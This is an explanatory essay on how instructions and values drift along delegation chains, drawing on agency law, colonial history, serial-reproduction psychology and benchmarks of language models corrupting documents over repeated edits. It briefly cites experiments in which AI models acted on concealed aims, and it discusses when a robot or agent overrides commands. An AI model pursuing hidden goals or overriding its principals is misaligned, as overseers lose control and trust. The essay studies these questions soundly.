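# Delegation at a Distance: How Instructions and Values Drift When the Agent Is Far Away

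## Delegation at a distance and the ways it can fail

To delegate is to give another party a task and some authority to carry it out. The principal is the person or body for whom the work is done. The agent is whoever acts for the principal, such as an employee, a colonial governor, a law firm, or an AI system. In most delegation, the principal can check on the work or at least contact the agent. In delegation at a distance, the agent has to act before it can ask the principal a question and get an answer.

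Control by the principal is part of the legal meaning of agency. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a standard summary of American common law, defines agency as a relationship in which both sides agree that the agent shall act on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". DeMott (2015), the Restatement's reporter, describes the agent in *Defining agency and its scope* as an extension of the principal, unlike a trustee, who is a substitute. The principal may send new instructions at any time, and the agent must interpret them in light of what the principal wants now. The principal keeps this right at a distance, but new instructions arrive late, so the agent has to infer the principal's current wishes from old letters.

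A subagent, as the American Law Institute uses the term, is someone whom an agent appoints to do what the agent had agreed to do for the principal. The agent needs authority to make the appointment and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. A series of such appointments is a delegation chain, and each step, at which somebody restates the task and passes it along, is a handoff. Reply time is the interval between sending a report and receiving an answer. *Inadvertent Expansion*, a book on territorial conquests that governments had not ordered, puts the reply time between Saint Petersburg and the Amur Basin in 1850 at five months or more.

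### The two conditions for a principal-agent problem

An agency problem, as the legal scholar Sitkoff (2013) defines it, arises whenever an agent takes "imperfectly observable discretionary actions" that affect the principal's wealth. Discretion is the range of actions an agent may choose from without asking. Sitkoff explains that removing it is a poor solution because a principal can rarely foresee every situation, let alone write an instruction for each. Even simple errands require some discretion. In an example from the open legal casebook *Agency*, a driver who must take a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's account without being told to, because the trip requires it, but he may not buy a games console.

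Discretion does no harm by itself, since a principal-agent problem can occur only under two conditions. According to *Inadvertent Expansion*, the agent must know things that the principal does not, and their preferences must differ. Eisenhardt's (1989) *Agency Theory*, a widely used review of the economic literature, gives nearly the same pair, namely conflicting goals and the difficulty or expense of checking what the agent is doing. Both are necessary because an agent with different goals has little room to pursue them when the principal sees everything, and an unwatched agent who wants exactly what the principal wants has no reason to cheat.

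Eisenhardt distinguishes two forms of the problem. Moral hazard is an agent's slacking without the principal's knowledge, as when a research scientist spends company time on a private project too complex for management to detect. Adverse selection is the appointment of someone who has misrepresented his abilities. In *Inadvertent Expansion*, moral hazard means that an agent takes larger risks because the principal will bear the consequences, which is closer to the term's meaning in insurance.

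Distance aggravates both conditions. An agent on the frontier knows more than his superiors, and they depend on his reports for what they do know. Shortly before one such agent conquered Zululand in 1879, the British colonial secretary Michael Hicks Beach complained, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph." A telegraph would have helped only in part, because Hicks Beach would still have relied on the agent's own account of events.

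The preferences of principal and agent can also diverge, even when neither is greedy. *Inadvertent Expansion* contrasts a "view from the capital" with a "view from the frontier". Ministers answer for the whole state, worry about other great powers and domestic politics, and see a border raid as a remote event. The officer who answers for one stretch of border finds the same raid immediate and real. Some of this gap would close if the ministers and the officer shared what they know. The rest is bias in the strict sense, meaning the difference between the action the agent prefers and the action the principal would prefer in the same circumstances.

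In the classical theory, Eisenhardt writes that if there is no goal conflict, the agent will behave as the principal would like, whether or not anyone monitors him. That is reasonable as a claim about effort and honesty, but it does not cover a distant agent who is perfectly loyal and acts on a garbled or outdated order. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) raises a related worry about AI systems. It argues that most present-day AI agents have no hidden agenda, though it cites experiments in which models did act on concealed aims. Even without a hidden agenda, a small mismatch of intent can spread down a chain of delegation if every agent executes whatever looks acceptable without examining it. This argument comes from organization theory and is not an experimental result, but it shows why the classical theory's two conditions are not a complete list of what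 goes wrong.

### One harbor, five explanations

Suppose the directors of a trading company write to their governor, four months' sail away, "Secure the harbor trade, but start no war." A reply takes at least eight months. The order contains a goal, to secure the trade, and a limit of authority, which is something the principal has withheld or forbidden. Here, the directors have forbidden starting a war. The governor writes to a captain on the coast, who lands two hundred men and seizes the harbor. Some months later the directors read in a single dispatch that the harbor is in company hands.

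That dispatch fits at least five different histories.

**The message was altered or misread.** The governor, condensing a long letter for a busy officer, writes "secure the harbor" and leaves out both the word "trade" and the ban on war. The captain then carries out the order he received. Alternatively, the full sentence reaches the captain, but as a soldier he takes "secure" in its military sense. Comparing the directors' copy, the governor's copy and the captain's paper would reveal an alteration. A misreading doesn't change the written order, so to detect one the directors would have to look at what the captain wrote before he landed and how other officers understood the same words.

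It would be wrong to call this captain disobedient. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026), a study of when machines should refuse commands, draws on earlier research to say that an agent can intentionally disobey a directive only if it is able to understand and obey it. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, notes that a machine with no autonomy, which cannot override anything, may still look rebellious to an observer because it has misinterpreted an instruction. The governor can fix the handoff by forwarding the original text or by asking the captain to restate the order before he sails. Dismissing the captain would not help, since his successor would get the same kind of letter.

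**The order went out of date.** When the directors wrote in January, nobody held the harbor, and a landing there would have offended no one. In March their government signed a treaty recognizing a neighboring king's claim to it. The governor received the January letter in May and passed it on word for word. The captain, who had never heard of the king's claim, landed in June and so committed an act of war.

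The evidence here consists of the dates when the order left, when the facts changed, and when news of the change could have reached the coast. The legal test is similar. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent's authority ends when circumstances should reasonably lead him to conclude that the principal would no longer assent, and a revocation takes effect only once he has notice of it. A captain could therefore rely on his order until he learned of the treaty, for example from a newspaper off a passing ship. The directors might invest in faster ships, attach conditions or an expiry date to their orders, or give the captain more discretion, but stricter obedience would make matters worse.

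**The agent wanted something else from the start.** The captain receives the order intact and in good time, and he understands it, but he still wants the harbor for the promotion or the glory. This is the principal-agent problem in the strict sense, and much of the evidence for it predates the order: he may have had debts, done something similar at his last post, collected boats and powder before the governor's letter came, or exaggerated the danger in his reports for a year. *Inadvertent Expansion* quotes Thomas Robert Bugeaud, who commanded French troops in Algeria, as saying that one should burn instructions to avoid the temptation of reading them. Clearer wording will not restrain such an agent, so the directors need better selection, different rewards, inspection, or a credible threat of punishment.

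**The agent's values changed after appointment.** When the captain arrived, he was cautious and shared the directors' horror of war. Six years later, he has buried friends after raids from the harbor, married into a family of local merchants, and come to think of the place as rightfully the company's. This is value drift, in which the agent's own aims move away from the principal's. Directors who screened him carefully at the start would have been right to appoint him. They could detect the change only by observing him over time, for example by seeing that he handled similar provocations differently in his first and sixth years.

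Drift is easy to confuse with a bias the agent had from the start. A man who always meant to take the harbor may have behaved well for years because he had no ships, so his earlier conduct is better evidence of his original values if he had both the means to act and a fair chance of escaping blame. The post may also have changed his recommendations without changing his values. If a replacement fresh from the capital looks at the same coast and recommends the same landing within a month, the disagreement with the directors probably comes from a difference in information. For genuine drift, the remedies are periodic, such as rotation, recall and renewed contact with home.

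**The agent made an honest mistake.** The captain has the right order, understands it, and wants what the directors want. At dusk he sees six armed ships making for the harbor, takes them for a rival's squadron, and lands his men to defend the company's warehouses, which he believes the ban on starting a war allows. The ships turn out to be merchantmen running from the weather. The directors might have done the same in his place, so this is not a failure of delegation. They should establish what he could have known at the time. Better signals or charts might help, or it might be best to change nothing. Punishing him would mostly teach the next captain to hold back when the squadron is real. If he had claimed seamanship he did not have, the fault would lie in his appointment, a problem known as adverse selection.

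In practice the causes combine, often at different links of the chain. Suppose the governor owns a share in a warehouse at the harbor and deliberately omits "start no war" from the instructions passed to the captain. The captain then receives an altered message, and it was altered because the governor wanted something different from what the directors wanted. If the directors examine only the captain's conduct, they will write clearer letters but leave the governor in office.

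They also depend on witnesses who have a stake in the outcome. A captain who wanted the harbor has a reason to report seeing a squadron at dusk. *Inadvertent Expansion* quotes a historian of the Russian Empire in Central Asia who wrote that the real power of local officers lay in "their monopoly of information". The most useful evidence therefore comes from sources the suspected person does not control, such as file copies of letters, sailing dates, and the accounts of rival merchants. Even with such evidence, some cases will stay undecided, and the directors will have to guess at a remedy.

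### When disobedience serves the principal

Some departures from an order are gains, though the captain's have so far looked like losses to the company. Mirsky uses the example of a guide dog trained to refuse its handler's command to walk forward into the path of a car. The dog disobeys the immediate order to serve a standing objective, the handler's safety.

Mirsky describes a five-step procedure for an agent in this position. The agent holds on to the standing objective, interprets the present order, infers the plan behind it, and checks whether carrying out that plan would fit both the objective and the order. If it would not, the agent mediates, which could mean proposing another plan, asking for clarification or, where necessary, overriding the command. Distance leaves the captain few options between obeying and overriding, because he would wait eight months for an answer to any proposal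 or question.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, put the gain from disobedience into mathematics. In their model a human and a robot want the same outcome, but only the human knows what that outcome is worth. In each round the human orders an action *o*, sometimes mistakenly, and the robot chooses an action *a*, which may or may not be the one ordered. Obedience is the probability that *a* = *o*. The autonomy advantage is the expected extra reward over following the order:

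Δ = E[R(*a*) − R(*o*)]

If the robot always obeys, *a* and *o* are identical and Δ is zero, so any positive advantage requires some disobedience. Milli and colleagues then consider a simplified case where each round is independent of the next. They prove that a robot that infers the human's preferences from the whole history of orders, and takes the best action according to that estimate, never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one. The two do equally well on average only if they always act alike, and blind obedience is the best policy only when the human's orders are perfect.

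In this model, mistaken orders come from human error, and delay is not included. But the same reasoning applies to an order that was right when it was written in January and wrong by the time it arrived in June. If the captain has heard of the treaty and stays on his ship, he has disobeyed the January letter but done what the directors would now want.

The result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the robot has no aims of its own, so the result does not justify disobedience by a captain seeking promotion. The second is that the robot's model of what the human cares about leaves nothing out. When Milli and colleagues removed relevant features from that model, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. When they added irrelevant features, the robot became more obedient and still outperformed blind obedience. Experience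 does not necessarily correct an incomplete model. According to *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation that analyzes the same kind of order-following, a robot with such a model keeps taking some wrong actions indefinitely. Milli and colleagues conclude that, for now, designers should err on the side of obedience.

The captain knows the harbor, the tides and the temper of the local ruler far better than the directors do, so he is well placed to see that a landing has lost its purpose. But the directors may have forbidden war because a loan falls due in the autumn or because an ally is wavering, and he can't see either from the coast. An agent who declines to do what the order required is therefore easier to defend than one who does what it prohibited.

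The distinction has exceptions. Mirsky imagines a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire, and few owners would object. The danger is obvious at the scene, and crossing the fence does little harm. To justify breaking the ban on war in the same way, the captain would have to know that a war would cost the company less than losing the harbor, but the figures he needs are in the directors' office.

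## How a message changes as it is passed on

The captain can weigh the directors' ban on war only if the governor includes it when restating their order. Psychologists have studied restatement for about a century by having people pass stories, drawings and warnings down a line. More recently, researchers have run similar experiments on language models, AI systems that read and write text.

### Bartlett's serial reproduction experiments

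Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, described the classic experiments in *Remembering* (1932). In his method, which he called serial reproduction, one person reads a passage and then writes it out from memory. The next person reads only that version and does the same, and so on. Bartlett used descriptive and argumentative passages, drawings, and folk tales, the best known of which is a Native American story called "The War of the Ghosts".

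The changes were large even in short chains. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few reproductions. Participants turned epithets into their opposites, moved events around, and reversed opinions and conclusions. In one series, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's sketch, and an owl became a recognizable cat. Bartlett wrote that participants nevertheless "may be very well satisfied with their efforts" and believe that they have left out only unessential matters. The economist Oliver Williamson later based a theory of control in large firms on this passage, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) quote in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. If Bartlett was right about his participants' confidence, directors have very little reason to rely on a governor's assurance that he passed on the substance of a letter, even when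 he is sincere.

Bartlett's choice of material probably exaggerated the effect. *Misremembering Bartlett*, by Ost and Costall, reports that he picked folk tales from unfamiliar cultures partly because he expected them to change a lot. He also thought that laboratory conditions encouraged people to shorten what they had read, but that his participants took more care than people do in everyday life. The participants worked alone, with no listener to object or ask questions. Ost and Costall argue that his data do not show that memory is always unreliable. On Bartlett's own theory, people fit new material into a schema, an organized body of past experience, so a story that already fits should change little as it is passed on. Bartlett wrote in 1923 that stories within one group often persist almost word for word.

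*Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (Wagoner, 2015) recounts that later psychologists also criticized Bartlett's studies as loose "pseudo-experiments", partly because the profession now expects experimenters to vary one thing at a time and test the result statistically. Bartlett's chains are good evidence of how far a message can change, but they don't give a reliable rate of change.

Roediger and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Bartlett revisited* that virtually every serial reproduction experiment they could find supported Bartlett's main finding that transmission is error-prone, and that longer chains make error more likely. Their own experiment separated the effect of passing something on from the effect of recalling it several times. Participants studied lists of associated words (for example *bed*, *rest* and *dream*), and either recalled the same list repeatedly or passed it from person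 to person. Those who recalled a list repeatedly remembered about as many words each time, but the number fell markedly along the chains. Participants also "recalled" related words that had never been on the list, such as *sleep*. The number of these false memories held steady in both conditions, so along the chains they made up a growing share of what people passed on.

### Random error and directed change

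A message can change through random error, which differs from chain to chain, or through directed change, which moves separate chains the same way. It takes more than one chain to tell which has happened. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, sent the same information down fifteen chains of up to ten people.

The topic was triclosan, a widely used antibacterial agent of disputed safety, about which the participants knew almost nothing. The first person in each chain spent eighteen minutes reading six press articles with differing views of it, then discussed it with the second person for as long as they liked. The second person then discussed it with the third, and so on. The researchers transcribed every conversation and tracked 61 points of information.

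In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 points, of which 13 reached the next conversation and 3 reached the last, all of them distorted. People in that chain also added seven new points, two of which reached the end. The chains also grew apart, as they would if the errors were random. On average, 53 percent of the points in one chain's message were missing from another's at the first position, and 87 percent were missing at the tenth. One group ended up talking about Greenpeace protests and another about breast-feeding.

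Both favorable and unfavorable statements about triclosan became rarer as the messages were passed on, but the favorable ones disappeared faster. On the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to the data, about 24 percent of the unfavorable statements remained at the tenth position, compared with 11 percent of the favorable ones. Most participants toned down the reassuring side, although some did the opposite. Those who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to pass on a more alarming message. This correlation was weak (0.25), and the researchers measured participants' opinions after the conversations, so the messages may have partly shaped those opinions.

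Listeners' opinions also shifted, by about 45 percent of the gap between their initial view and the message they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues simulated this feedback on a computer, with each person's opinion moving toward the message and then influencing what he passed on. A warning grew stronger in groups that started out worried and weaker in groups that started out calm, often regardless of which way the original message leaned. Even a balanced message in a neutral group could become strongly alarming or strongly reassuring after fifty handoffs, because the chance loss of information from one side early on shifted the next person's opinion, which then biased what he passed on. Random errors can therefore produce a consistent slant within a chain, and the direction can differ between chains that began with the same words.

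A message can also change toward what its receivers expect. Before his work on memory, Bartlett showed people simple designs for a fraction of a second and asked them to draw what they had seen. Wagoner describes how one person who called a design a pick-axe drew it with pointed prongs, while several who called the same design an anchor drew its ring too large. When everyone in a chain shares an expectation, such changes add up. *Many Mickles Make a Muckle* offers evidence that gender stereotypes re-emerge this way when people who share a slight memory bias pass information about others along a chain.

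### Why chains drift toward what people already believe

In 2007, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish modeled this drift mathematically using chains of Bayesian learners, people who combine what they hear with what they already believe according to the rules of probability. According to *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks* (2024), they found that, under certain assumptions, the beliefs in such a chain come to match the learners' shared prior, which is what they believed before they heard anything.

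Let *h* be a possible meaning of a message and *d* the words that a person receives. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability *p*(*h*) for each meaning and updates it:

*p*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*)

He then picks a meaning at random according to these updated probabilities and writes new words to express it. Suppose the people at one position in the chain already hold each meaning as often as the prior predicts. Their words then occur with probability *p*(*d*) = Σ *p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*), summing over meanings. The next person settles on a particular meaning *h*′ with probability Σ *p*(*h*′ | *d*) *p*(*d*), summing over possible words. This equals *p*(*h*′), so people at the next position also hold each meaning as often as the prior predicts. If there is also some chance of getting from any meaning to any other, the distribution of meanings approaches the prior as the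 chain gets longer, whatever the first message was.

In a simple example, a line of officers pass on an order to "secure" a harbor. Each believes that 70 percent of such orders mean occupying the harbor and 30 percent mean protecting trade. Each writes a fresh letter to the next, and his wording points to the meaning he has in mind nine times out of ten. The directors want trade protected and write the first letter just as carefully. The probability that an officer believes the order means protecting trade is 72 percent for the first officer, 55 percent for the second, 45 percent for the third and 35 percent for the fifth. By the tenth it is 30 percent, the same share the officers assumed before reading any letter. It would also have been 30 percent if the directors had wanted an occupation, so the tenth officer's belief is almost no evidence of what they wrote.

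The assumptions are demanding. The officers must share a prior, know how reliable the letters are, and hear only from the person before them. They must also pick each meaning in proportion to its probability. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (2021) lists this, along with enough repetitions, among the conditions for interpreting such chains. If each officer instead chose the more probable meaning, he would in this example always follow the wording of his letter. The chain would still lose the original order, but it would settle at an even split between trade and occupation rather than at the prior.

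A simpler calculation shows how quickly the original fades. Suppose a report contains a number, everyone in the chain expects the value *m*, and each receiver keeps a share *k* of the report's departure from that value. If the first report gives *x*₀, then after *n* handoffs:

*x*ₙ − *m* = *k*ⁿ (*x*₀ − *m*)

Suppose a scout counts 100 enemy ships where everyone expects 20. With *k* at 0.8, the first receiver passes on a count of 84. After five handoffs, 33 percent of the surprise remains (0.8⁵ = 0.328), and the count is down to 46. After ten it is about 29, so the admiral hears of a nearly ordinary fleet even though each officer made only a modest correction toward what seemed plausible.

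The same calculation implies that the expected parts of a message are fairly safe, because people who forget them will tend to put them back. The unusual parts are more likely to be lost. Officers who assume that trading companies avoid wars should therefore preserve a ban on starting one better than officers who assume the opposite, even though the second group most needs to hear it.

### When the original survives

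The decay depends on each person seeing only the previous person's version. If every officer receives the directors' own letter, each reads it through only his own expectations, so a share *k* of the message remains at every level, rather than the *k*ⁿ that a chain would leave.

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested a partial version of this remedy with fourteen chains of eight people. Half the chains were about nuclear energy and half about food additives. The first person read four articles that balanced dangers against advantages, and each later person read only the previous person's message. At the sixth position, the researchers split every chain in two. In one branch, the sixth person read the original articles as well as the fifth person's message, and in the other, the sixth person read only the message.

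Seeing the articles again reduced the share of statements that the sixth person distorted from 61 percent to 20 percent. It also led people to add more statements that the fifth person had left out. But the messages about nuclear energy had become more negative along the chain, and the articles did not significantly reduce the share of negative statements. With only seven chains on each topic, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement, but it suggests that someone who hears a slanted summary before seeing the original may correct the facts and keep the slant. Officers should therefore probably read the directors' letter before the governor's account of it.

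Providing more evidence at each handoff can also help. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) proves that, for one kind of Bayesian learner, a suitable schedule for how much data each learner receives will keep the average estimate close to the first learner's. A second source may also help. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that one experiment found better transmission when people learned once from each of two demonstrators than twice from the same one. Involving more people is not enough if they all have the same expectations. In *Bias and population structure in the actuation of sound change* (2015), which models how pronunciation changes across a population, the average still converges on the average of the prior.

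### Chains of language models

Language models make it easy to run many long chains. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed texts through six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. In the main experiment, each chain used a single model, which at every step received only the previous step's text and one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. With twenty starting texts and five runs of every combination of model, instruction and text, the experiment produced 1,800 chains of fifty steps each.

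At each step, Perez and colleagues measured the text's toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it was), positivity, reading difficulty and length. They then fitted a straight line relating a text's value after fifty steps to its starting value. The slope works like *k* above, except that it covers fifty handoffs at once. They call the value toward which texts converge an attractor, and it takes the place of the expected value *m*. Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this sense. Unlike Griffiths and Kalish, Perez and colleagues did not have to assume that the models hold prior beliefs. This is an advantage because, as *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) points out, neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

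Texts converged more when the instructions were freer, most when the models had to continue them and least when they had to rephrase them. Toxicity fell quickly to near zero, while rephrasing left the overall spread of positivity roughly unchanged. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts and GPT-4o-mini to lengthen them. Results after the first step did not reliably predict later ones. When the models were told to take inspiration from the text, Mistral-7B at first produced less toxic writing than the smaller Llama model, but after nine steps the Llama texts were much less toxic.

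For delegation, this suggests that an agent who must restate an order will preserve it better than one who must develop it into a plan and pass on only the plan. The evidence is indirect, since none of the four measures would reliably detect that "start no war" had been dropped from a letter. All six models are also now old.

As Perez and colleagues note, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield reported in 2023 that chains of retellings by a language model favored much the same content as human chains, including stereotypes and information about threats. However, people introduced more new material than ChatGPT in the serial retellings compared in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*. The paper suggests that people recall their own experience of the story as well as its wording, which might lead them to invent more.

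### Documents after long delegated editing

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) reports a test closer to office work. The three Microsoft researchers gave 19 language models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes, computer code, subtitles and descriptions of crystals. Most of the documents were 3,000 to 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

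Laban and colleagues measured damage without a human judge by using pairs of instructions that cancel out. A model might first split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge those files back into one in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result is the original ledger. Ten round trips make twenty interactions. Each interaction was a separate session in which the model saw the current files and some irrelevant ones, but no earlier version, so this resembles a chain of agents even though the same model performed every step. For each field, the researchers wrote a program to compare the content of the final document with that of the original, so that changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it a lot.

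The table gives average scores for six of the models, where 100 means the content came back intact. The last column shows the share of runs with at least one critical failure, defined as a loss of ten points or more in a single round trip.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
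| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

After twenty interactions, the three strongest models had lost an average of about 25 percent of document content, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50 percent. As in the telephone-game experiment, early results predicted later ones poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored nearly the same after two interactions but were sixteen points apart after twenty.

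The losses grew more slowly than the *k*ⁿ pattern predicts. If GPT 5.4 had kept 94.3 percent of the remaining content on every round trip, it would have scored 56 after ten and about 5 after fifty. It scored 71.5 after ten, and 58.7 in a longer test of fifty, probably because the damage was uneven. Critical failures account for about 80 percent of the loss, and between them the models often returned a document almost perfectly. Nearly half of GPT 5.4's runs had no critical failure in twenty interactions. The better models made their first large mistake later but were not much better at avoiding small ones. Someone who inspected two or three handoffs could easily find nothing wrong in a chain that later lost a third of a document.

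The kind of damage also differed between models. Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest mostly altered it, which is harder to notice.

GPT 5.4 did worse on longer documents, scoring 91.4 after twenty interactions on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Removing the irrelevant files raised its usual score from 71.5 to 77.8. Four of the models scored an average of six points lower when they could open files and run code, even though this might have spared them from retyping whole documents. Laban and colleagues tested only a basic set of tools, however. Scores also varied by subject. Seventeen of the 19 models kept Python code intact, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the researchers' standard of 98 points in only 11 of the 52 fields.

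After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes the benchmark as a stress test of work with little human checking between steps. The scores measure damage to content, not whether a model completed a useful task or satisfied a user. Microsoft adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialized tools, and that the experiment did not test such systems. Real users also seldom undo every edit they request. The figures are likely to become outdated quickly, since only sixteen months separate the GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 versions in the table.

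Verifying a message takes more than keeping a copy of the original. Laban and colleagues tried replacing their specialized comparison programs with general-purpose measures of similarity, including one that used GPT 5.4 as the judge. These measures captured at most a quarter of the variation in the specialized scores. A checker with both versions of a document still has to know which differences matter in that field, just as a clerk comparing the governor's letter with the directors' would have to know that omitting "start no war" matters more than omitting a greeting.

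## How control weakens with each level of delegation

The directors of a trading company care more about what the captain on the coast does with their instructions than about the wording that reaches him. The standard economic model of this gap between intention and action comes from Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). Williamson asked why firms do not grow without limit, and argued that the head of a firm loses some control with every level of management between the head and the workers.

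He defined control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies, and control loss as the rest. In passages that van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn quote, he gives two reasons why an added level reduces control. First, reports going up and instructions going down are restated one more time, with the kind of errors Bartlett found. Second, the head of the firm, whose day was already full, can learn about the new parts only by giving up some detail about the old ones. Both losses occur even if everyone in the firm wants the same thing, and conflicting aims make them worse.

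### A model of compounding loss

Suppose each superior has *s* subordinates and the firm has *n* levels, counting the head as the first. The bottom level then has *s*ⁿ⁻¹ production workers. An intention reaches them through *n* − 1 handoffs, and each handoff keeps a share *a* of what remains:

control = *a*ⁿ⁻¹

output = (*as*)ⁿ⁻¹

One unit of output is what one worker produces when all of his work serves the head's purposes. The table gives output in these units for a firm in which every superior has five subordinates.

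| Levels | Production workers | Control if *a* = 0.9 | Output if *a* = 0.9 | Control if *a* = 0.95 | Output if *a* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 90% | 4.5 | 95% | 4.75 |
| 3 | 25 | 81% | 20 | 90% | 23 |
| 4 | 125 | 73% | 91 | 86% | 107 |
| 5 | 625 | 66% | 410 | 81% | 509 |

With five levels and *a* = 0.9, the 625 workers produce as much as 410 perfectly directed workers would. A five-point difference at each handoff becomes a difference of about sixteen points of control at the bottom.

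Output still rises with every level, so control loss alone doesn't stop the firm from growing. The limit comes from wages. Williamson assumed that pay rises by a fixed ratio β from each level to the one above. If *P* is the price of a unit of output after materials and *w*₀ is a production worker's wage, profit is:

*P*(*as*)ⁿ⁻¹ − *w*₀ Σ *s*ⁱ⁻¹βⁿ⁻ⁱ

where the sum runs over the levels *i* = 1 to *n*. Suppose a fully directed worker produces twice his wage, and pay rises by half at each step up. If *a* is 0.9, the firm earns most with three levels and 25 production workers, and with five levels it makes a loss. If *a* is 0.95, it earns most with seven levels and 15,625 workers. The model's prediction about size is therefore extremely sensitive to a quantity that nobody can measure to within a few points.

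A head who wants fewer levels can give each superior more subordinates, but each subordinate then gets less attention. Counting the head, a firm with a hundred workers at the bottom needs three levels if each superior has ten subordinates, and four if each has five. If *a*, the share of intentions that survives each step down, is 0.9 in the three-level firm, 81 percent of the head's intentions reach the bottom. The four-level firm does better only if closer supervision raises *a* above about 0.93.

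### Whether losses are constant and never cancel

Levels don't all lose the same share, but assuming they do has little effect on the total by itself. If four successive handoffs keep 95, 90, 85 and 80 percent, 58 percent survives, compared with 59 percent if each handoff keeps the average of 87.5 percent. As with the edited documents, early handoffs are a poor guide to later ones. Someone who saw only the first handoff would have predicted that 81 percent survives all four. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* bases its simulations of firms with three to eleven levels on the same model and includes cases where control deteriorates from level to level.

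That paper also simulates a second reporting line as a remedy. If two independent lines each deliver an instruction intact 66 percent of the time, at least one correct version arrives 88 percent of the time. When the two versions differ, the subordinate still has to work out which is correct.

Control can also weaken over time between the same two people. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated a superior who needs reports to give good orders, and needs to know what is happening to ask for the right reports. The subordinate is honest, and only small random errors enter each exchange. In eight of ten runs of 100 decisions each, control lasted for a while and then collapsed permanently. They conclude that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable. But in an earlier version of the simulation, the quality of the reports was simply proportional to the quality of the requests,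 and control never collapsed. They considered this unrealistic and made reports deteriorate faster than requests. The simulation shows that small errors can compound, but the claim that collapse is inevitable depends on that change.

The second assumption is that losses never cancel out. If a tenth of the directors' instructions go wrong at the governor's desk, the captain's clerk is unlikely to correct them by accident. But when an instruction has only two possible readings, a second misreading restores the original meaning. If each of four handoffs reverses such an instruction one time in ten, it arrives correctly 70 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent in the model.

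In 1980 the economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller challenged the assumption more directly. In their equation, a level receives the message *X* from the level above, passes on *b* times that message, and adds a new error μ:

*X*(below) = *bX*(above) + μ

They argued that effective monitoring could bring *b* below one. Errors made near the top would then shrink at each later step, and their model allows an organization to grow indefinitely without becoming less efficient. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than its original. The equation supports them, because multiplying by *b* shrinks the directors' message along with the errors. To correct an error without weakening the message, people at each level need another source of information, such as the original letter or enough knowledge of the trade to see that the order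 makes no sense.

Marris and Mueller also held that errors grow in proportion to the length of the chain. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn call this illogical, since a fixed error rate can only damage what is still correct. The two sides may be describing different quantities. If each handoff adds an independent error of equal size to a number, such as a count of ships, the variance of the total error grows in proportion to the number of handoffs. The share of instructions that arrive intact instead shrinks by the same factor at each handoff, as in the original model.

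Extra levels can also remove errors when they have the power to refuse. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) compares firms where two people must both approve a project with firms where either can approve it alone. If each reviewer independently accepts 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones, requiring both approvals lets through 64 percent of good projects and 9 percent of bad ones. Requiring only one lets through 96 percent of good projects and 51 percent of bad ones. A captain's proposal to seize a harbor would benefit from this filtering as it went up for approval, but orders sent down usually don't, because nobody below is supposed to approve them.

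### What causes the loss

The model takes *a* as given. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009), a survey of the later theory, treats much of it as an attempt to derive *a* from what managers and workers have to gain.

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, assumed that people dislike effort and that supervisors inspect them at random. A worker caught shirking loses his pay for the time he shirked, while a worker who isn't inspected receives full pay. An owner who supervises everyone himself can run only a small firm, because the more workers he has, the less often he can inspect each one and the more they shirk. He can expand by hiring supervisors, but they also dislike effort, so he has to inspect them too.

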